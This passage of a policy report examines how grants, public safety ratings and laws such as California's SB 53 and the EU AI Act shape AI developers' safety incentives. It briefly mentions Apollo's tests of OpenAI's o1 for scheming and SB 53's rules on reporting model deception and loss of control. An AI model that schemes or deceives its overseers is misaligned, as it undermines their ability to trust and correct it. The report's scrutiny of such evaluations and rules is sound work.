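The OpenAI Foundation could give far more than all three funds. In June 2026 its head of AI resilience, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It planned to start with defences against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for organisations that cannot afford much of it, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The model safety work, which bears most directly on developers' incentives, includes independent institutions to evaluate models and public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely.

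Zaremba promised to share the grants "publicly soon". Five months later, on 5 November, the ten latest items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page did not include a list of AI resilience grants, though one introduced the 2026 grantees of its community programme. Until the foundation publishes the list, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $130 million is for model safety or whether any of it pays people to examine OpenAI.

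The foundation has little record to judge by. In 2024 it gave about $7.6 million, including $1 million to the Forum's fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research, according to Observer. It gave about $41 million in 2025, but $40.5 million of that appears to have gone to community organisations. Manifund could find only three publicly named staff on the AI resilience team and no way for outsiders to apply.

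### How research could change what pays

Research can give firms more reason to act safely by making safeguards cheaper. Apollo's monitors could do this for any company that runs AI agents. Public money has a clear role when a method would help many firms a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method costs £1 million to develop and would save each of five developers £300,000. No developer would pay for it alone, but together they would save £1.5 million. If they split the cost equally, each would gain £100,000, but a developer that let the other four pay would gain more. A grant would fund the method without relying on the developers to share the cost. If the method would instead save one developer £2 million, that developer would have reason to fund the work itself, and a grant would mostly replace its spending.

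After researchers publish a method, a developer's engineers still have to notice it, check that it works on much larger models than the researchers used, and build it into a product. None of these funds' grants requires a company to do this. Even a method that works may not lower the cost of a safeguard enough to make the safeguard profitable.

A second route is to make harm measurable. Customers, insurers and courts can only penalise firms for dangers they know about, so a good test raises the chance that carelessness costs a firm money. In one of the Systemic grants, Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. In the Forum's round, Nemesys Insights is building what appears to be a benchmark for attacks on industrial control systems and studying how much AI helps people carry them out. Such measurements can go out of date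 quickly. About a year passed between the Forum's call for proposals and its announcement of the winners. Newer models can appear in that time, as they did during Anthropic's trial on biological weapons.

Someone also has to act on the measurement. A developer that pays for a test can ignore a bad result unless it has promised to respond or a customer finds out.

Funded research can change incentives most strongly through a regulator, which cannot sensibly require a safeguard that nobody has shown to work. The Health and Safety Executive's project could do this most directly, because British employers already have legal duties to manage risks at work and the Executive enforces many of them. It could add a proven method to its guidance without a new law, and a chemical plant that ignored the guidance would run a greater risk of prosecution after an accident. That would be a sector-wide incentive,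 although the penalty would come from existing law and the grant would supply only the method. Most of the other projects lack a comparable regulator.

When the institute launched the Systemic grants, it also noted the government's promise of "highly targeted legislation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Such a law could require developers to use methods from the Alignment Project. Without one, they can adopt only the methods they find useful.

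### Evidence that anyone used the results

Developers use outside safety research. OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model included Apollo's tests for scheming, and Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 used virology tests that SecureBio helped build. But OpenAI first published Apollo's findings before the Forum's fund requested the proposals that led to Apollo's grant. The fund was backing a group that developers already valued, so their later use of Apollo's work would be weak evidence that the fund caused that use.

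All three funds' announcements list applications, awards and aims, but none names a company that has adopted a funded result or cites a formal evaluation of the programme. The lack of results is understandable for the Alignment Project, whose grantees had been working for less than a year in late 2026. The Forum's fund made its first grants in 2024, so it should have more to report.

The institute could evaluate its funds fairly cheaply, starting with the finalists that did not win. There were 41 such teams in the Alignment Project and 62 in the Systemic grants, and their proposals were probably close in quality to those of the weaker winners. If most of these teams did the research anyway with other money, the grants changed little. If most dropped it, the winners' research probably depended on the grants. An evaluator would then have to ask developers and deployers which results they had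 used and what they would have done without them. This second step matters more for incentives, and it depends on companies' willingness to answer.

### What developers gain by paying

OpenAI said its contribution to the Alignment Project did not "influence the existing process" for choosing projects and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support, according to a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The dates are consistent with this, since the timetable put the first selection stage in September 2025 and OpenAI announced its contribution the following February. At the average award, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 of the 60 projects.

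OpenAI also argued that outside teams can pursue ideas that may not fit any one company's plans, and that some research should be useful even if today's methods for building AI stop working. This is the best argument for taking developers' money, because grants for such work are the least likely to displace developers' own spending. Refusing the money would have meant fewer projects, and a pool with more than a dozen backers gives each of them less control than a direct grant would.

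Developers still gain from contributing. They can use the results, recruit from the teams, and point to the contribution when critics accuse them of neglecting safety. They also support a field in which most projects make it easier to act safely and few give developers more to lose by acting unsafely. All 11 titles in the Forum's second round concern the behaviour of AI systems, their misuse or defences against it. None is about legal liability, company governance or slowing development. The fund had asked for technical proposals, so this doesn't show that anyone rejected such work, but a fund can shape a field through the subjects it invites, before anyone reviews an application.

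The institute has a conflict of interest because it also tests developers' models. It advertises "priority access to top models" in its recruitment material. The companies provide that access, and three of them now help to pay for the institute's research fund. A developer that disliked a test report could reduce both its funding and the institute's access to its models. The £5.6 million is probably too little to sway a government body, but losing access to the models would hurt the institute's testing. METR also depends on developers for access, but not for funding.

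Advisers can have conflicts of interest too. The UK AI Security Institute lists Bengio among the experts who guide the Alignment Project's direction, and his nonprofit, LawZero, won one of the fund's grants. Reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and nothing suggests that he took part in the decision about LawZero. But the announcement that features LawZero's project does not mention his role as an adviser, and the institute could easily have added a sentence on how it handled that role.

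### Funders with shares in AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation has the largest financial stake. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing that valued the foundation's holding in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares. If a safety finding reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, the foundation would lose almost $1.7 billion, about 13 times what it planned to give in its first resilience grants. Bret Taylor chairs both the foundation and OpenAI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities have raised concerns about the foundation's independence and accountability. A grant to an evaluator that publicly criticised OpenAI would be good evidence against those concerns, and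 the missing list of grants could show whether the foundation has made one.

Coefficient Giving has tried to remove part of its own conflict of interest. It sometimes invests in AI and biosecurity companies instead of making grants. On 22 October 2026, according to Manifund, it announced that by default it and Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, would keep no stake in these companies and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim is for them to have no financial interest in the companies their AI policy grants affect. By the end of 2027, Coefficient Giving expects to have invested several hundred million dollars in this way, but nobody can be sure what the shares will be worth.

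The policy prevents the two organisations from profiting when an AI company they back succeeds, but they still have some financial interest in its success. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says that Coefficient Giving has supported the charity for 15 years and made its largest-ever grant to it in August. If the donated shares rise in value, the charity needs less from Coefficient Giving, which can spend the difference elsewhere. This gives Coefficient Giving a much weaker financial interest than owning the shares would. Manifund describes the policy as covering only what the two organisations invest in, not any AI shares that their donors own personally.

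AI safety research is likely to become more dependent on money from AI companies. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs. At the listing price, 5 percent of the company is worth more than $50 billion, though much of that may go to causes other than AI safety. As The Next Web points out, the money comes from the same few companies whether founders, employees or the firms give it.

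Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that setting limits on AI is a natural job for philanthropy because government will not move as fast. He said of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Donors whose wealth comes from those companies can still pay for scrutiny of them, especially if they sell their shares first or commit the money several years in advance, so that a grantee cannot lose its next payment over a critical report.

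## Public ratings of AI developers

Unlike a research grant, a public rating can put pressure on a developer that doesn't want to take part, but only if customers, staff, investors or regulators act on the score.

Two groups have rated the major developers repeatedly. Since 2023, a team led from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says the index was meant to encourage developers to share more. Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute has published the AI Safety Index, which grades how responsibly companies develop and release AI.

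### Who pays

The Future of Life Institute relies mostly on one gift. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. In 2023 the institute took in only $624,714 and covered its deficit from that gift. Buterin attached no conditions, and he has since said the donation does not mean he agrees with the institute's current politics, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*.

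None of the companies that the Future of Life Institute rates can cut its income, which protects the rating from them. The institute's *Finances* records that Elon Musk provided early money for its grants, and his company xAI now has an F. The institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* rules out donations from AI companies and gives donors no part in decisions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who has sat on the board since the institute was founded and may be heavily invested in AI himself. Outside experts set the grades, and nothing suggests that Tallinn influenced them.

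The Stanford index is an academic project, and its funding is harder to trace, but its authors list their ties to companies and governments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and that another author, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

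### How the raters arrive at a score

| | Transparency Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | 100 disclosures, one point each | 37 indicators in six areas |
| Evidence | Reports by 7 companies, and the raters' own research on 6 | Public documents, and a survey that 5 of 9 companies answered |
| Who grades | Two team members, separately, who then settle differences | Seven outside experts, each grading some of the areas |
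| What companies can do | Contest a draft score and add information | Answer the survey before grading |
| Result | Points out of 100 | A US letter grade, from A+ (4.3) to F (0) |

A typical transparency indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run. The two scorers agreed on 89.4 percent of their decisions. Companies could then reply, and their corrections and additions raised the average score by nearly 10 points. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that left it to the raters. Part of that gap exists because only the company can disclose unpublished information, though companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

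Companies can also avoid a score by refusing to take part. The Stanford team contacted 23 companies and rated 13. It wrote its own reports on six important developers that had not sent one, including Anthropic and xAI, but left the rest unrated. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and received no score, although Microsoft had sent a report for the previous edition.

The AI Safety Index depends more on judgement. Its graders include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who worked on the model of subsidies to racing developers. The graders choose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each area, then averages the six areas.

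### Five companies over three editions

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Each average covers a different set of companies (10, then 14, then 13), so the averages don't reliably show how any one company changed. The table shows scores for the five large developers that appeared in all three editions. The 2023 and 2024 scores are calculated backward from the changes that Wan and colleagues report.

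| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Average of the five | 38.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 |

(One passage of the 2025 paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

The fairest comparison is between 2023 and 2024, because the raters used the same 100 indicators both times. The five companies gained 11.6 points on average, about half the headline figure. Amazon accounts for half of that gain, and OpenAI improved by one point.

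In 2023 the raters searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, so a company could gain points by mentioning something the raters had overlooked. But much of the gain in scores came from information that had not been public before. Companies in the 2024 edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and every company that had been in the first edition disclosed some. This is the best evidence that either rating changed what developers did. The disclosures appeared in reports written for the index, six months after the first scores, and the companies probably would not have published them in that form otherwise.

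By 2025 the five companies' scores had fallen almost to their starting level. That doesn't prove the companies had become as secretive as before, because the raters had replaced 55 indicators, adapted 36 and kept only nine unchanged. Some of the adapted indicators were stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with almost any description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained the model to have.

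Some companies, however, disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025, which is a minor omission. Meta made a more serious one when it published no list of the kinds of harmful request that Llama 4 should refuse, as it had done for Llama 2. The number of companies willing to write a report also fell from 14 to seven.

Other companies became far more open, even under the stricter indicators. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. General pressure to disclose would be unlikely to move companies in opposite directions. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company values transparency.

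### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The first edition of the institute's ratings, in 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C, while the others got D+ or lower and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The table compares the two latest of the four editions.

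| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score behind the 2026 grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | F | 0.33 |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell 0.02 short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. Anthropic fell 0.04 short of a B−, which would have contradicted the headline that no company did better than C+. In an area graded by five experts, a mark one full letter higher from a single expert would have raised OpenAI's overall score by 0.03, enough to keep its C+.

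The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so its editions are easier to compare than Stanford's. But it also added a panel member and two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which makes xAI's fall from D to F hard to explain. The company stopped answering the survey, and graders cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children on a large scale, which the new incidents indicator would cover. Meta's rise is easier to explain, since it published a fuller safety framework and did more testing. But the institute notes that American and European compliance deadlines were approaching, so Meta may have been preparing to comply with the law.

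### Who acts on a score

Business customers are the most likely to care about these ratings, because a bank that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. The transparency scores fit this idea. Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 22.5. But these averages cover only 13 companies, and Amazon scored 39 even though it sells to businesses. Business customers may also ask suppliers for the information directly, without looking at the index.

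eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told readers in the technology trade that the grades raise questions about how suppliers govern themselves, while warning that they don't certify a model as safe to use. That is still some way from a lost contract. Neither rater reports a customer that changed supplier, or an investor that withdrew, because of a score. Such decisions are usually private, but a rating that regularly cost developers business should have produced at least a few complaints about it.

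Some evidence suggests a weaker effect. The five Frontier Model Forum members rated in Stanford's index all finished in the middle of the table. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If so, the index gives them a reason to disclose a minimum of information. It did not have that effect on xAI, which scored 14.

Sixteen companies promised the US government that they would protect their models from theft, but by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their precautions. The two counts cover different groups of companies, but Wan and colleagues attribute some of the disclosures to the index. A published description gives outsiders something to check, though it doesn't show that the precautions are any stronger.

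In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, the largest retreat of the past year, but its grade stayed at C+ and it still ranked first. One of the experts wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But safety frameworks are only one of the six areas graded, so lowering Anthropic's grade there by a full letter would have reduced its overall score by only 0.17.

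Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too. The institute grades developers against a fixed standard, but customers can only choose among existing companies. When the leading developers all weaken their pledges together, a customer who wants a safer supplier has no better option, and none of the developers loses business to the others.

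Ratings may have more effect through governments. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 index contributed to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act and to a bill in Congress. Bommasani also links the index to European policy through his work on the European code. Regulation makes the index's influence harder to measure, however, because Europe now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Stanford matched its 2025 indicators to that summary. Scores should therefore rise in the next edition whether or not any company cares about its ranking.

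Without these two ratings, developers would still have faced some public scoring. The nonprofit SaferAI grades safety frameworks, and the institute uses its indicators. The institute also draws on AI Lab Watch, a one-person project last updated in September 2025. An endowment at least allows a rating to continue long enough for companies to expect the next edition.

### Better scores without better safety

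A company can raise its transparency score without making anything safer. By a rough count, only 25 of the 100 indicators deal with risks, safeguards, monitoring after release or accountability. Others cover water use, the company's organisation chart or what it pays for licensed data. These matter for other reasons, but a developer could publish all of it and still test its models badly. IBM scored 95 points, but its rated model cost about $10 million to build, so its openness is weak evidence of how a frontier developer would handle a dangerous model.

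Wan and colleagues treat transparency as a means to other goals, because journalists, customers and legislators can't respond to what they don't know. They found that 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only three published evidence that their safeguards work. Good results on capability tests help to sell a model, whereas evidence of risk could be used against the company in court.

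The AI Safety Index is meant to measure conduct, but it relies on much the same documents. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It partly compensates by looking at track records. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, for example, but graders marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising it. Two other indicators have little to do with safe conduct. One gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey, and the other for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled.

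NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral objected that the framework does not suit a company that releases open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer. The objection has some merit, since a developer can't monitor a model running on someone else's computer. But Mistral also scored only 18 on the transparency index, where open developers tend to do better, and the model Stanford rated was closed.

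Another objection is that safety tests may partly measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with their general ability. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models, trained with more computing power, also scored better on safety. For instance, a model may do better on a truthfulness test built from factual questions simply because it knows more. A developer could then present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety, which is what the title means.

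This would be a serious problem for a rating built on benchmarks, but in the AI Safety Index they make up only four of the nine indicators in one area, or about 7 percent of the overall grade if every indicator counted equally. Several graders also pointed out that good benchmark results coexisted with serious harm, and the institute now advises readers to treat these results as a minimum. The two indicators it added in 2026 concern what companies and their products did in the world, where a more capable model has no automatic advantage.

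Neither rater expects reputational pressure to be enough. Tegmark complained in December 2025 that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding standards, The American Bazaar reported. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to make companies disclose more about many of the subjects they now hide, and they suggest that governments consider requiring disclosure.

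## Laws on frontier developers and the funded groups that argued for them

California already requires some of that disclosure under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union can now fine developers that break its rules on general-purpose AI models. Grant-funded groups were among the sponsors of the California bills, so funders could claim some credit for whatever these laws achieve.

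### How SB 1047 failed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first attempt, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut a model down before training it. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

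In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and campaigning for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* names three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of CAIS; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), they argued that it regulated how companies build models instead of the harm people do with them, and that it would make California less competitive. OpenAI added that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections.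 Opponents concentrated on the testing and safety requirements, which would probably have cost developers the most.

The legislature passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in one chamber and 29 to 9 in the other, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. Supporters did not believe these were his real reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous accounts from supporters, points to Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote and who apparently lobbied against the bill. This shows that Conway had access to Newsom, but not that he changed Newsom's mind.

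### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on their recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must:

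- publish a safety framework, describing its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its security and its use of outside evaluators
- follow that framework, and publish any important change with a justification within 30 days
- summarise its risk assessments, and any outside evaluators' part in them, whenever it releases a new frontier model
- send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

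These risks are catastrophic ones, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have to publish only basic facts about each model. All developers above the threshold, whatever their size, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

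A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. The law protects employees whose job covers these risks if they report a danger, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that they can sue over retaliation themselves.

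SB 53 doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model. The developer chooses its own thresholds and doesn't have to say when it would halt development. The law's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if it clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

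### Who paid, and whose influence the drafts show

Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project, a policy group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $516,000 from Jaan Tallinn for Encode. It recommends $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which had already received $520,000 in advance. Three of the bill's other registered supporters, the AI Futures Project, AI Lab Watch and ALTER, were listed for another $2.5 million in total. All of this money was for general support or a whole project, so the amount spent on the bill is unknown, and some may have arrived after Newsom signed it. The fund also recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, too late to have paid for the SB 1047 campaign.

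Industry has far more to spend. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, roughly a hundred times what Tallinn gave the two sponsors that year. The fund's money was for elections across the country, so the two sums did not compete directly over SB 53, but legislators elsewhere could see that backing similar bills might make them targets. One of the fund's first targets was Alex Bores, an author of New York's bill. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

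The drafts of SB 53 show the opponents' influence more clearly than the sponsors'. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, which lists the changes, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 before the last amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models costing over $100m | Developers with revenue over $100m | Developers with revenue over $500m |
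| Independent audits | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute, 30% for repeats | $10m | $1m |

The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers are not covered. Some of these changes contradicted the advice of Newsom's experts, who had stressed independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. One change made the bill slightly stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July version counted only risks to more than 100 people, and the final version lowered the number to 50.

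A passage that exists because of a grant is much harder to find. Encode AI (2025) itself credited the experts' report when it welcomed Wiener's main additions in July. The easiest contribution to trace is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers that appears in both bills. Astral Codex Ten credits the idea to Economic Security California Action's side of the coalition. But CalCompute needs separate funding from the legislature, and it does not penalise careless developers.

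The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a donor-funded research group, says in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it sent comments on a draft of the experts' report, recommended substantive changes and was satisfied with the final version. The comments are public, so the contact is well documented, but their effect on the report is not. LawAI names no passage that the experts changed on its advice, and it could have been satisfied with the report without having influenced it. Comparing the draft and the final report with the comments would show whether any changes match LawAI's recommendations.

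The best argument that the funded groups made a difference is less direct. Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto, and probably no expert panel for SB 53 to build on. Although SB 1047 failed, it may have mattered more than anything the groups later wrote. However, Wiener was already interested in AI, labour unions and children's groups also supported SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. California might well have passed a disclosure law a year or two later without the sponsors.

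### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, and gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, but the 72-hour deadline stayed. An audit requirement had already been dropped, after what the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes as months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

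Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Parts of the law start in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the date for the safety framework and the yearly audit. The maximum fines match New York's, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that developers also pay fees towards the cost of enforcement.

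The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York had no clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. The Illinois audit fills that gap. But auditors check a developer against its own standards, so one with a lax framework could pass easily. It's also unclear who will do the audits. Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) quotes a trade group's director as saying that no American company has accreditation to audit frontier models. A representative of the Secure AI Project replied that ways to audit them exist. Grants for training auditors or developing standards could have a fairly predictable effect here, because they would make a legal duty easier to enforce.

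SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously, and NYU Stern notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology companies lobbying against it. Companies had reasons to want a law like California's. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to pass matching state laws, which would create a national standard in practice.

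Congress could still override the states. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's Democratic sponsor published an outline in November that would let stricter state laws survive. Democrats had just won both houses, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their Senate majority at 56 to 44. Most bills need 60 votes there, so some Republicans would have to agree.

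### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines.

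A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. LawAI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that signed. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the code is backed by a law, so a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

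LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, also gave the Commission's AI Office legal advice on the code's safety and security chapter, and Rishi Bommasani of the Stanford transparency index helped write the code. These documented roles are better evidence of influence than a general claim in an annual report, but they don't establish what the chapter would have contained without Winter and Bommasani. The Act already required a code, and the AI Office would have found other lawyers.

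### Eleven minutes or eleven days

The American and European laws differ most in the size of their fines. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows the maximum fine under each law for a developer with Anthropic's $47 billion of yearly revenue, and the expected fine at different chances of being caught and fined the full amount.

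| Maximum fine | Equivalent in revenue | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m (California; first offence in New York and Illinois) | 11 minutes | $10,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| $3m (repeat offence in New York and Illinois) | 34 minutes | $30,000 | $300,000 | $1.5m |
| $10m (SB 53 before the last amendments) | 1 hour 52 minutes | $100,000 | $1m | $5m |
| 3% of revenue, $1.41bn (EU) | 11 days | $14.1m | $141m | $705m |

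If the chance of detection rises tenfold, so does every expected fine. Whether that changes a decision depends on how much the developer saves by breaking the rule. Suppose a required check would cost the developer about $18 million, as much as the week's delay in the inspection example. A single $1 million fine would not make the check worthwhile even if the developer were certain to be caught. The European maximum fine would make it worthwhile once the chance of paying that fine passed about 1.3 percent.

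The comparison slightly overstates how much heavier the EU's fines are. Three percent is the maximum, and the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. The percentage also applies to revenue from the previous financial year, which may be much lower than the current rate for a fast-growing company. Under the American laws, fines for several violations could add up, and a $1 million fine is heavier for a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, where it equals about 17 hours of revenue. But it would take many violations for American fines to approach the European maximum.

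This limits what better enforcement can achieve. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Whistleblowers and Illinois's auditors should also make violations harder to hide. These measures all raise the chance of a fine, but a large developer could afford to pay it. A federal proposal from June 2026 would have changed developers' incentives more. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or nearly three days of revenue.

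Older laws may be more expensive to break. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

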